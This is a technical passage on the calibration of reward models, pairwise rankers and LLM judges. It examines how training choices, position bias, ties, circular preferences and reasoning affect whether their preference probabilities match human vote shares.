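The derivation above assumes that the model sees each vote once. On a second pass, training treats a pair with one recorded vote for A like a pair for which everyone would vote A. Widening the gap always lowers the loss on that pair, from 0.51 at a gap of 0.41 to 0.03 at a gap of 3.48, and the loss never reaches zero. A large model can eventually memorise individual votes, and it then gives similar new pairs inflated gaps too.

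Kaufmann and colleagues saw signs of such overfitting on MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each. A Bradley-Terry model was more accurate on held-out MultiPref pairs after two training passes than after three, but more accurate on the RewardBench 2 benchmark after three. They measured accuracy, so this isn't direct evidence of overconfidence. But a developer who chose the number of passes by benchmark score would have picked the model that predicted the annotators less well. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) guards against overconfidence by recalibrating the probabilities of open reward models on half of each dataset before using them. The corrected probabilities match the labels better on the two datasets it plots.

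Filtering the votes changes the share that the model learns. Bai and colleagues excluded every comparison where the crowdworker chose the weakest preference strength available. Suppose 45 of the 60 people who prefer A on the loan pair do so clearly, but only 20 of the 40 who prefer B do. Excluding the weak votes raises A's share from 60% to 69% (45 of 65).

Filtering can also distort probabilities when it doesn't change the share of votes for each response within a pair. For example, a model might be unable to tell apart two equally common kinds of pair. If people prefer the longer response 90% of the time on the first kind and are evenly split on the second, the model should give the longer response a 70% chance of being preferred. But if the filter removes 80% of the votes on the second kind because people felt little difference between the responses, the longer response wins 83% of the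 remaining votes. Bai and colleagues applied the same filter to their test data, so their calibration plot couldn't have detected either problem.

Ties raise a similar difficulty because the Bradley-Terry model has no outcome for them. If 30% of people prefer A, 20% prefer B and 50% are indifferent, A's share is 0.60 if ties are dropped and 0.55 if each tie counts as half a vote for each response. Either definition is reasonable, but a probability learned under one will look miscalibrated when evaluated under the other.

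Some reward models also train with a margin $m$, replacing the usual loss with $-\log\sigma(d-m)$ to push the chosen response's score further above the rejected one's. With a margin of 1 on every vote, the gap that minimizes the loss for a 60/40 pair rises from 0.41 to 0.73, which converts to 68% under the Bradley-Terry formula. A true share of 90% becomes 96%. The order of the responses stays the same, so an accuracy test wouldn't detect the change. Margins that vary with the strength of preference, as in Meta's Llama 2, distort some pairs more than others.

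Mixing datasets creates errors that an overall calibration test can miss. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly on helpfulness or mainly on harmlessness did much worse than chance at judging the other quality. A model that can't tell which quality is being judged will output an average of the two shares, as in the earlier example of coding and advice. That average is correct for the mixture even though it is wrong for each part. Averaging alone therefore doesn't explain why their model trained on both datasets was underconfident on the mixture, and they offer no explanation.

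Circular preferences cause a similar failure no matter how much data there is. In the population that Munos and colleagues constructed, each of three responses beats one of the others by two to one and loses to the third by the same margin. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same score, so it outputs 50% for every pair, although the true share is 67% or 33%. If a researcher shuffles the order within pairs, the first response listed wins half of them, and the model's expected calibration error is zero.

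In this example, the fitted scores do correctly predict each response's overall win rate against its opponents in the training data, which is one half. Raising a response's score changes its gap with every opponent at once, so at the best fit its prediction errors across opponents cancel out. With a different mix of opponents, the predicted and actual win rates would no longer match.

### Pairwise rankers

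A pairwise ranker avoids the circularity problem by giving a number to each pair of responses instead of each response. *LLM-Blender* (Jiang, Ren and Lin, 2023) combines answers from several language models, using a ranker that reads the prompt and two candidate responses together so that it can compare their details directly. With eleven candidates there are 55 pairs, and the ranker fills a matrix with a logit for each comparison and derives an overall ranking from it. The same project released PairRM, the best-known small pairwise ranker, in November 2023. PairRM has 0.4 billion parameters and was trained on human preferences.

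If $f(x,A,B)$ is the logit that a ranker gives to A over B, the logistic function turns it into a win probability:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(f(x,A,B)\big).$$

The earlier derivation carries over with $f$ in place of $d$. A sufficiently flexible ranker trained with cross-entropy on fresh single votes will learn the log-odds of the true share, and repeated passes, filtered votes and margins will distort its probabilities in the same ways. But the logits for A over B and B over C no longer determine the logit for A over C. For the circular population, a ranker can output 0.69, the log-odds of two to one, for every pair around the circle. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, chose PairRM as the preference model for their self-play method partly because human preferences can be circular.

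This freedom doesn't guarantee better predictions. Wu and colleagues cite experiments by Munos and colleagues in which a pairwise model was more accurate than a Bradley-Terry reward model. But *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) lists mixed results for two 27-billion-parameter models from DeepSeek, one of each type. The pairwise model scored higher on the original RewardBench, 87.1 to 81.7, but lower on a benchmark of human preferences, 65.8 to 68.3. These scores measure accuracy. PairRM's release notes say its agreement with human preferences approaches GPT-4's, which is also a claim about accuracy. A ranker can pick the same winners as people while its probabilities are far too extreme, and PairRM can give extreme margins even to near-identical responses.

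A ranker's probability can also depend on which response comes first. A reward model avoids this error because it scores each response separately, so swapping them only changes the sign of the gap. Suppose a ranker gives A a logit of 6 over B when A comes first, and a logit of 0 when B comes first. Averaging the logits gives 3, or a probability of 95%. Converting each logit to a probability and then averaging gives 75%. Both methods remove the dependence on order, but they give very different probabilities to train on. The difference is small for moderate logits and grows as they become more extreme.

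Generative rankers work in nearly the same way. They are language models that read both responses and then predict the token "A" or "B". If the raw scores of those tokens are $z_A$ and $z_B$, normalising over the two tokens gives

$$\frac{e^{z_A}}{e^{z_A}+e^{z_B}} = \sigma(z_A - z_B),$$

so the difference between the token scores plays the role of $f$. Ordinary language model training also minimises cross-entropy. Fine-tuning such a ranker to predict single votes therefore has the same ideal solution as training PairRM on them, whereas a judge that has never trained on votes has no comparable reason to be calibrated.

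Li and colleagues compared two ways of dividing 50,000 labels for fine-tuning. One used 5,000 prompts with ten labels each, which show the model an estimated share directly. The other used 50,000 prompts with one label each and rewarded the model with a proper score, so it had to learn the shares from many single outcomes. The labels came from Gemini, so even perfect calibration would mean matching Gemini's simulated voters.

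### Calibration on questions with correct answers

Thies and colleagues ran one of the broadest calibration tests of reward models, covering all the Bradley-Terry models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. For each prompt, which has one correct response out of four, they converted the four scores into each response's probability of being the best. They then pooled these probabilities across all four positions and computed the expected calibration error (ECE) over ten equal bins. They excluded the "Ties" category, whose prompts have several correct answers, and two models whose training method produces scores that can't be converted this way.

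Models with a lower ECE tended to rank higher on the leaderboard. This correlation was strongest for the categories that test safety and whether a response stays on topic, and weakest for mathematics and precise instruction following. Thies and colleagues suggest that in the last two categories, a small slip can make a response completely wrong, so a model's confidence is a poorer guide to correctness. They chart individual results only for the ten best-calibrated models.

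Part of this correlation may come from the benchmark's design. When every prompt has one correct response, the ideal model gives that response a probability of 1, which makes it both perfectly accurate and perfectly calibrated. A reward model that had learned what share of people prefer each response would score worse, for the same reason as the ideal classifier that Baan and colleagues scored against majority labels. A model that gave all four responses the same score would be useless but have an ECE of zero, because each response would get a probability of 0.25 and a quarter of the responses are correct.

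Another reason for caution is that the formula for converting scores to probabilities in the appendix of Thies and colleagues' paper divides each raw score by the sum of the four, while the Bradley-Terry model requires exponentiating the scores first. For scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, exponentiating first correctly gives 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. Dividing the raw scores gives 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5, which aren't probabilities. The paper mentions exponentiating elsewhere, so the formula may be a misprint, but the size of the reported errors depends on which version the code used.

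### Tests against repeated human votes

Tests of population shares need several votes on each pair. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) released the individual annotations behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Annotators disagreed about which response was better on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. Zhang and colleagues read samples of these disagreements and attributed most of them to things like length, formatting and vague prompts, and only a minority to errors in the responses. A share of 0.60 on such a pair reflects a real difference in taste, and more careful annotators wouldn't necessarily move it towards 1.

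Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models on MultiPref in two ways, once on the majority label for each pair and once on every annotator's vote. They also tested Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a large open reward model. The table shows the average probability that each model gave to the response it favoured:

| MultiPref pairs | Skywork | Trained on majority labels | Trained on every vote |
|---|---|---|---|
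| No annotator opposed the majority's choice | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Most annotators called it a tie | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

Majority labels raised the average probability by 12 points on agreed pairs and by 8 points on ties. Theory predicts this increase, since a majority label leaves out the minority's votes. Skywork's average of 0.76 on ties is too high under at least one natural definition. If more than half of the annotators call a pair a tie, and each tie counts as half a vote for each response, neither response can have a share above 0.75. If ties are dropped instead, the few remaining votes could all favour one response, so the figure alone doesn't prove overconfidence.

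The models did worse at recognising contested pairs, on which some annotators significantly preferred A and others significantly preferred B. These pairs made up 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a model gave a contested pair a smaller reward gap than it gave a pair without this split. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Their Bradley-Terry models were right 44% to 49% of the time, even when trained on every vote. Skywork was right 49% of the time, and Nemotron, a 70-billion-parameter reward model, was right 40% of the time.

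A model that gives its preferred response the same probability on every pair can be calibrated overall while being too confident on pairs where raters disagree and too cautious on pairs where they agree. This is a failure of resolution more than of calibration. Training on the model's log-odds would push the policy equally hard on both kinds of pair. Overall averages can also hide errors that depend on a response's source. *CHARM* (2025) reports that reward models overvalue responses from particular language models.

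### Predicting a distribution or a strength

A single score cannot show that half of readers love a response and half dislike it, so some newer reward models predict a distribution of scores for each response. The simplest kind predicts a mean and a variance. Zhang and colleagues trained one on all the annotators' labels. They treated a difference between the two responses' rewards of less than 0.5 as a tie, up to 1.5 as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. The model identified contested pairs 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, and was about as accurate as the Bradley-Terry models. A version that predicted the full distribution of five-point ratings reached 65% on HelpSteer2 but was slightly less accurate.

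Researchers usually turn two distributions into a preference probability by computing the chance that a random draw from response A's distribution beats a random draw from response B's. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* does this with a fixed set of ratings, and shows that the Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which each response's quality follows a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, with a fixed width. The paper's formula counts only strict wins. If two responses have identical distributions spread evenly over ten ratings, each gets a 45% chance of beating the other, and the remaining 10% is the chance of a tie.

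Independent draws also ignore that the same people judge both responses. Suppose half of the raters are generous and give A a 4 and B a 3, while the other half are strict and give A a 2 and B a 1. Everyone prefers A, but independent draws can pair a 2 for A with a 3 for B, so they give A only a 75% chance of winning. The predicted preference is 25 points too low even though the model has both rating distributions exactly right. Zhang and colleagues allow for correlated ratings during training, using the share of annotators who called a pair a tie, but their tests use only the separate means and variances.

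Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, drop the assumption that the distribution has a particular shape. Their model refines random noise step by step into a reward, as image generators do with pictures, and running it 32 times gives a sample of possible rewards. They compared these samples with repeated human ratings of helpfulness in HelpSteer2. The average distance between the predicted and actual distributions was 0.80 points on the five-point scale, against 1.03 for a baseline that predicts the same overall distribution for every response. On ratings of correctness, their model did better than the baseline on this measure but worse on the other two they report.

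The samples formed separate clusters for 63% of the responses on which raters were polarised, but also for 38% of those on which raters nearly agreed, so many of the apparent disagreements weren't real. The sampling method may contribute to this, because Wang and colleagues use guidance, a technique that exaggerates how much the output depends on the particular response. A setting of 1 would reproduce the distribution that the model learned, and their standard setting is 7. The samples are still useful for spotting doubtful verdicts. On one benchmark of helpfulness, accuracy rose from 81% to 88% when they discarded the 30% of pairs with the most overlap between the two sets of rewards. This shows that the model ranks pairs by uncertainty in roughly the right order, which is a weaker property than calibration.

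Halpern and colleagues use several reward models instead of one to represent disagreement. Each model votes for the response it scores higher, and the weighted share of votes is the preference probability. Two models with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 that rank the loan pair in opposite orders reproduce its 60/40 split exactly. Three models can reproduce the circular population. On four datasets, ensembles of two to four models already had a lower squared error than a single model that always sides with the majority. But this baseline is weak, because on the loan pair it has a squared error of 0.16, while a single Bradley-Terry model that outputs 0.60 has none.

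Kaufmann and colleagues keep a single score but add information about preference strength. Their method, ResponseRank, sorts the comparisons within each group by an indicator of strength, such as how many annotators agreed, and trains the model to give stronger preferences larger score gaps. Using annotator agreement on MultiPref raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3 percentage points over an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Using the strength that annotators stated raised it by 0.6 points, which could be chance, and using response times didn't help.

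Thies and colleagues expect this approach to give better-calibrated probabilities, but the measure that Kaufmann and colleagues introduce to test it can't confirm that. The measure is the correlation between the sizes of the true and predicted gaps, which stays the same if every predicted gap doubles, even though doubling would turn the loan pair's 60% into 69% and a 90% preference into 99%. The training loss doesn't ensure the right scale either. For a comparison on its own, the loss reduces to the Bradley-Terry loss, but within a group each gap also has to fit the order of strengths, so the gap no longer has to equal the log-odds of the vote.

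## Token probabilities from judges that answer directly

A general language model can act as a judge without training on votes. The researcher shows it a question and two responses, tells it to answer with the letter of the better one, and reads the probability it gives each letter before it writes anything. This takes little compute, because one pass through the model produces both a verdict and a probability. But the procedure does nothing to make that probability match how people vote.

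### From prompt to number

After reading the prompt, the judge gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. Exponentiating each score and dividing the result by the sum of all the exponentiated scores gives that token's probability of coming next. The researcher keeps only the probabilities of "A" and "B" and rescales them to add up to 1.

Rescaling hides how much probability the two letters had originally. Suppose a judge gives "A" 0.30 and "B" 0.01, and the other 0.69 goes to "Response", the start of a longer answer. Rescaling raises A to 0.97. But if the judge would follow "Response" with "B" 80% of the time, it would choose B in 56% of its answers.

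Fathullah and Gales (2025), in *Generalised Probabilistic Modelling and Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Comparative LLM-as-a-judge*, avoid this by writing the start of the judge's answer themselves. When their judge compares summaries, its answer already begins with "Summary", so nearly all the probability for the next token falls on "A" and "B". Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, may not have avoided it. Their prompt asks for the letter inside double square brackets, but they describe reading the logits of the bare letters at the first token, where a judge following the prompt would write a bracket. Unless their code supplies the brackets, they are comparing two tokens that were both unlikely at that point. Reporting the combined probability of "A" and "B" before rescaling would show whether the judge was likely to write either letter there.

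Rescaling also discards any probability on a tie. If a judge gives A 0.30, B 0.10 and a tie 0.60, rescaling gives A 0.75, while counting the tie as half a win for each response gives A 0.60. As log-odds, these are 1.10 and 0.41. Forbidding ties in the prompt doesn't solve the problem, because the judge then has to put the tie's probability on A or B, and when the responses are equally good, something irrelevant such as their order may decide which.

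Providers of commercial models reveal few or none of the logits. *Aligning with Human Judgement* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) used the five most likely tokens from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If "B" isn't among the five, the researcher knows only an upper limit on its probability. Treating that probability as zero makes the preference probability 1 and the log-odds infinite, so the log-odds can't be used as a reward difference.

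### Why the number need not be a vote share

Before any preference training, a language model learns to predict the next token of existing text. Training minimizes log loss, so a good predictor's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. For a judge's prompt, the probability of A would match how often A comes next in text of this kind. That frequency depends on who writes such comparisons, and it need not equal the share of a product's users who prefer A.

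Most of the evidence on next-token calibration comes from questions with known answers. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on medical licensing questions. When GPT-4 gave its chosen answers an average probability of 0.96, it was right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability. These figures measure calibration to correctness, and a probability of 0.96 would be far too high as an estimate of the vote share for the loan pair.

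Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, can push the probabilities further towards 0 and 1. Suppose a judge starts with the correct 0.60 for the loan pair. Reinforcement learning then gives it one point whenever its verdict matches the vote of a randomly chosen person, so answering "A" earns 0.60 points on average and "B" earns 0.40. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by the exponential of its average reward divided by β. The log-odds become

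$$\log\frac{0.60}{0.40} + \frac{0.60-0.40}{\beta}.$$

At β = 0.1, the judge's probability for A rises to 0.92, and at β = 0.05 to 0.99. The judge now agrees with voters more often, but its probability greatly overstates the size of the majority.

Ordinary post-training mostly rewards helpful answers rather than verdicts, so how far this effect carries over to judging has to be tested. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that models trained with Bai and colleagues' method looked "very miscalibrated" on several tests. Dividing all the logits by 2.5 largely fixed this, which suggests that training had multiplied the log-odds by roughly the same factor. The same division would turn the loan judge's 0.97 into 0.80. The paper warns that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort probabilities in ways that dividing the logits can't fix.

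*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter Mistral base model, a version fine-tuned on example answers, and that fine-tuned version after further training with DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. The paper attributes the difference to the training losses. Fine-tuning on examples uses log loss, which rewards accurate probabilities, while DPO's loss doesn't reward accurate token probabilities. This test also used answers to questions, and it covers only one family of models.

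Badshah and colleagues compared verdicts directly with human preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between answers from two models. They used 2,000 pairs and left out ties. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, agreed with the users 75% of the time and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.218. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 0.97. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B agreed with the users 80% of the time and had an ECE of 0.138.

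More accurate judges aren't necessarily better calibrated. Fathullah and Gales compared models from the Qwen2.5 family with Flan-T5, an older model, on SummEval, a dataset of summaries with human ratings. The Qwen models ranked the summaries more accurately but were more overconfident.

### Position bias and the two averages

A judge's probability often changes when the two responses swap places. For example, a judge might give response A a 0.95 chance of being better when A comes first but 0.40 when A comes second, which reverses its verdict. Researchers therefore usually run both orders and combine the results.

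Averaging the probabilities gives 0.675. As with pairwise rankers, averaging the log-odds gives a different answer. The log-odds are 2.94 and −0.41, and their mean is 1.27, which the logistic function converts to a probability of 0.78.

The second method has a clear justification if position adds a constant to the log-odds. Let $d$ be the log-odds that the judge would give A without any position bias, and let $b$ be the bonus for coming first. Then

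$$\frac{(d+b)+(d-b)}{2} = d,$$

so the bonus cancels exactly. In the example, $d$ is 1.27 and $b$ is 1.67. Averaging the probabilities instead pulls the result towards 0.5, because the logistic curve flattens at the ends and the bonus therefore raises 0.78 by less than the matching penalty lowers it.

Position may affect the judge in other ways, and the right correction depends on how. A judge might ignore the content on some fraction of its answers and choose the first response. The gap between 0.95 and 0.40 would make that fraction 55%. On the other 45% of its answers, the judge would have to choose A 89% of the time to produce the observed probabilities, and neither average gives that figure.

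| Effect of coming first | Judge's probability for A without it | Method that recovers it |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a constant to the probability | 0.68 | Averaging probabilities |
| Adds a constant to the log-odds | 0.78 | Averaging log-odds |
| Makes the judge choose the first response on a fixed fraction of answers | 0.89 | Neither |

Running both orders on many pairs can help tell these apart. If position adds a constant to the log-odds, the log-odds for the two orders should differ by the same amount on every pair, which here would be 3.35. Fathullah and Gales build this assumption into a ranking model as a "home advantage" and estimate one constant from all the comparisons. Every pair then doesn't have to be run twice, but a single constant can't correct a bias that varies between pairs.

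Neither kind of averaging corrects overconfidence. If people split 60/40 on this pair, then 0.68 and 0.78 are both too high. A judge that triples the true log-odds on every pair would output 0.77 for a 60/40 split, even after log-odds averaging had removed all its position bias. If a judge assigns A a probability of 0.97 in both orders, both averages are also 0.97.

Averaging probabilities can nevertheless make an overconfident judge look better calibrated, because it moves any pair with order-dependent results towards 0.5. On SummEval, it cut Flan-T5's calibration error from 0.098 to 0.028 for judgments of coherence, and from 0.119 to 0.062 for relevance. Badshah and colleagues also averaged probabilities, and their calibration errors on Chatbot Arena fell by a smaller proportion:

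| Judge | ECE, one order | ECE, average of both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.218 | 0.138 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.207 | 0.169 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.201 | 0.151 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.138 | 0.112 |

Accuracy rose by only one or two percentage points, so most of the improvement came from lower confidence rather than better verdicts. Averaging lowers confidence more on pairs where the judge is more sensitive to order, and that sensitivity may have little to do with how much people disagree about the pair.

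Badshah and colleagues turn the averaged probability $\bar p$ into a measure of uncertainty, its entropy:

$$H = -\bar p\ln\bar p - (1-\bar p)\ln(1-\bar p).$$

Entropy is zero when the average is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 0.69 at 0.5. The pair in the example has an entropy of 0.63, close to the maximum. A judge that gave A a probability of 0.675 in both orders would produce the same entropy, so the measure doesn't distinguish position bias from real uncertainty.

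They then accept only verdicts whose entropy is below a limit. Using pairs with human labels, they set the highest limit that keeps the error rate among accepted verdicts below a chosen level, with a small safety margin. With errors limited to 10%, Llama-3.1-70B accepted 58% of the Chatbot Arena pairs, and 9.9% of those verdicts disagreed with the human label. The guarantee on the error rate holds on average for new pairs from the same source. It covers verdicts rather than probabilities, so a judge could be right on 90% of the accepted pairs while giving nearly all of its verdicts a probability of 0.99. Filtering a training set this way would also tend to remove the pairs on which people disagree.

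### Asking for a probability instead

A researcher can also ask the judge to state the probability as a number. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, by Eddie Landesberg, tries this on the same 490 pairs as the token probabilities in the earlier reliability table. Those token probabilities were mostly above 0.8 or below 0.2, and the average gap between stated and observed frequency across the five bins was 0.27. When the judge stated the probability that A was better, the average gap fell to 0.12:

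| Range of stated probability | Average stated probability for A | Observed win rate of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.2 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 0.88 | 0.76 |

The improvement is larger on the log-odds scale. In the top bin, the token probabilities averaged 0.98 and A won 61% of the time, so their log-odds were almost nine times too large. The stated probabilities averaged 0.88 and A won 76% of the time, so their log-odds were about 1.7 times too large. The stated probabilities also separated the pairs better. A's win rate ranged from 12% in the lowest bin to 76% in the highest. For the token probabilities, it ranged from 31% to 61%.

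Both averages count every bin equally, and the paper doesn't give the number of pairs in each. Weighting the bins by size would probably raise the figure for token probabilities, as noted earlier, and the figure for stated probabilities could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.23. Even if the 490 pairs were spread evenly, each bin would have only 98, and its observed frequency would have a standard error of about five percentage points. The ranking of the two methods looks fairly reliable, but the size of the difference doesn't.

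The experiment also changed both the prompt and the way of reading the answer. One prompt asked for A, B or a tie, along with a confidence rating from 1 to 5, and the token calculation ignored the tie. The other prompt asked only for a number between 0 and 1. The appendix that reports the results doesn't name the judge, although the paper's main pairwise tests used GPT-5. The observed win rates come from reference scores supplied with the dataset, and the paper doesn't show that these scores reflect human votes.

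Landesberg suggests that asking for a probability forces the judge to deliberate about its uncertainty. But the prompt forbids any explanation, so the judge can't reason in writing. It may instead produce moderate numbers because people usually state moderate probabilities. The experiment can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

Stated confidence can have a low calibration error and still fail to separate correct verdicts from wrong ones. Badshah and colleagues asked each judge for a verdict and a confidence score from 0, a "total guess", to 1. For Llama-3.1-70B on Chatbot Arena, stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.073, about half that of the token probabilities. But a correct verdict had higher stated confidence than a wrong one only 47% of the time, no better than chance, compared with 74% for token probabilities. A judge that always stated about 0.8 would produce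 much the same pattern. Landesberg's judge did better, perhaps because the prompt asked about the two responses rather than about the judge's own certainty.

### Probabilities that contradict each other

Each probability from a judge comes from a separate prompt, so the probabilities for different pairs need not be consistent with each other. Qian, Sun and colleagues tested this in *Who can we trust?* (2026) with eight open models of up to 9 billion parameters. The models compared every pair of summaries of the same article in both orders, and Qian and colleagues averaged the two probabilities. They then fitted a Bradley-Terry score to each summary twice, once using the probabilities and once using only the winner of each comparison.

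For six of the eight judges, using only the winners gave rankings closer to the human ones than using the probabilities did. For Qwen2.5-7B's judgments of coherence, the rank correlation with human scores was 0.51 using winners and 0.45 using probabilities. If a judge's probabilities followed a Bradley-Terry model exactly, both methods would produce the same ranking, even if the judge were overconfident and doubled all its log-odds, because doubling the fitted scores doesn't change their order. The sizes of the preferences therefore contained errors that varied from pair to pair, which rescaling all the log-odds by the same factor can't remove. For a judge like this, soft labels could be worse training data than hard ones.

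Averaging over all eight judges reversed the result. The correlation across four qualities was then 0.49 using probabilities and 0.47 using winners, presumably because some of the errors cancelled out. These are ranking results, so they don't show that the averaged probabilities were calibrated.

Qian and colleagues also counted how often a judge's preferences among three responses were circular. Judges with more circular preferences generally gained more from discarding the probabilities, though Mistral-7B was an exception. On a dialogue dataset with six responses per conversation, the average rate was 0.44 for judgments of how engaging a response was. That is above the maximum possible if every pair has one winner, because six responses form 20 groups of three and at most eight of those can be circular, a rate of 0.40. The count may have used probabilities from before the order averaging,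 in which case it mixes position bias with circular preferences.

Their remedy is a model that learns a separate scale for each judge along with the rankings, without human labels. It gives more weight to judges whose preferences fit a single ranking. On the summaries, this raised the correlation slightly, from 0.494 to 0.505. The method rewards consistency rather than agreement with people. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that if most of the judges consistently favour longer responses, that bias can survive in the combined ranking.

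### Agreement across prompts and within them

A judge's scores can agree well with reference scores overall and still be poor for comparing two responses to the same prompt. Suppose two responses to an easy question have reference scores of 0.9 and 0.8, and two responses to a hard question have 0.3 and 0.2. A judge scores them 85, 90, 20 and 25. The correlation is 0.97 because the judge scores the responses to the easy question much higher than those to the hard one, but for each question it gives the worse response the higher score.

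Landesberg measured this effect with 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts and four responses to each. GPT-5 scored every response separately from 0 to 100. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Choosing the top-scoring response gave 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect judge would have given. Adding a deliberately unhelpful response to each set raised the overall correlation to 0.82 without making the judge any better at the harder comparisons.

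Preference training depends on the within-prompt figure, because anything that shifts both scores equally cancels out of their difference. Part of the weakness came from coarse scores. GPT-5 used only about 20 different values, and two responses to the same prompt tied 67% of the time.

When there were only two responses, comparing them directly recovered much of this lost information. On 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 60% to 4%, and the share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21% to 61%, although 500 easy pairs with an unhelpful response inflated these figures. With four responses, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each response separately. Pairwise comparison achieved 69% of the possible improvement, against 80% for separate scores, with GPT-5 on 40 prompts, and 12% against 26% with the smaller GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts.

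## Judges that reason before they answer

Many current judges write out an analysis of both responses before giving a verdict, which can make the verdict more reliable. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) tested a small Qwen 3 judge with its thinking mode on and off. Thinking made the judge less sensitive to every irrelevant influence in the test, including the order of the responses. AI companies now train their models with judges that write out their evaluations. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, list the judges used to train DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3, among others, and note that no company states in its report whether its judge's scores are calibrated.

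### What the final token measures

A reasoning judge has usually named the winner in its analysis before it gives its verdict. If the analysis ends with "so Response A is the better answer", the next token is almost certain to be "A", even if the judge could easily have written an analysis that favoured B. The token's probability shows how well the verdict fits the analysis, not how likely the judge was to write that analysis.

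The judge's overall probability for A has to average over all the analyses it might have written. If $x$ stands for the prompt and both responses, and $z$ for one piece of reasoning,

$$P(A \mid x) = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\,P(A \mid x, z) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P(A \mid x, z_i),$$

where $z_1,\dots,z_n$ are separate samples of the judge's reasoning.

Suppose a judge evaluates the loan pair ten times. Seven analyses favour A and three favour B, and each time the judge gives its final token a probability of 0.99. The average probability for A is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 0.70, whereas a single run gives either 0.99 or 0.01. The log-odds are 4.60 or −4.60 for a single run and 0.83 for the average. If 60% of people prefer A, the expected Brier score is 0.45 for a single run and 0.25 for the average.

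Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) measured this effect in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* by asking judges for a verdict with and without a brief explanation first. They computed the standard deviation of the verdict's probability distribution, which is 0.5 for an even split and 0 for certainty. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with human votes, GPT-4o's average fell from 0.114 without reasoning to 0.012 with it. On a pair with those values, the probability of the favoured response would rise from 0.987 to 0.9999. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average fell from 0.331 to 0.186, equivalent to a rise from 0.87 to 0.96. When Anthropic used a reasoning judge's preferences as training labels in its Constitutional AI method, it clamped the final-token probabilities because they were so extreme.

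Reasoning can still improve the probabilities if it makes the verdicts accurate enough. With reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MT-Bench rose from 76.5% to 80.0%, and its squared error against the average human vote fell from 0.135 to 0.126. GPT-4o's squared error was always lowest without reasoning, although reasoning slightly raised its accuracy on MT-Bench.

Wang, Zhang and Choi also found that reasoning made severe position bias more common, which seems to contradict the Qwen 3 result. The difference may come from the models or the length of the reasoning. Extreme probabilities also make any remaining position bias look worse, because when a verdict changes with the order of the answers, its probability goes from nearly 1 to nearly 0.

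### Votes from repeated samples

Since the probability of each final token is close to 0 or 1, averaging these probabilities is almost the same as counting verdicts. Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that weighting each verdict by the probability of the text that led to it added little, so they count verdicts instead.

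Vote shares from a few samples are imprecise. If a judge picks A 70% of the time, its share over ten samples has a standard error of 14 percentage points. If it picks A 90% of the time, all ten samples will pick A about a third of the time, which gives a share of 1 and infinite log-odds. Finding the judge's usual verdict takes fewer samples than measuring its share. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) ran two small OpenAI judges 50 times on each of 29 closely matched pairs. On average, 11 runs were enough to match the majority verdict of all 50 runs with 95% probability. Measuring a 70% share to within ten points would take about 80 runs.

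Taking more samples from one judge brings the share of votes for A closer to that judge's own rate of choosing A, which need not match the share of people who prefer A. If the judge always picks the loan response with the friendlier tone, A will win every vote even though 40% of people prefer B. The share of votes also depends on settings that don't affect what people prefer. Lowering the sampling temperature makes the votes more uniform, and in Yagubyan's tests, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning reversed the majority verdict in 25% of cases.

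Reinforcement learning can also make the votes more uniform. Rewarding correct verdicts favours any reasoning that reaches the usual answer, just as it raises the probability of the answer token in a judge that doesn't reason. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes training Google's Gemma 4 as a judge this way. In 78% of the groups of sampled judgments, every sample picked the same side, so the vote share would have been exactly 0 or 1.

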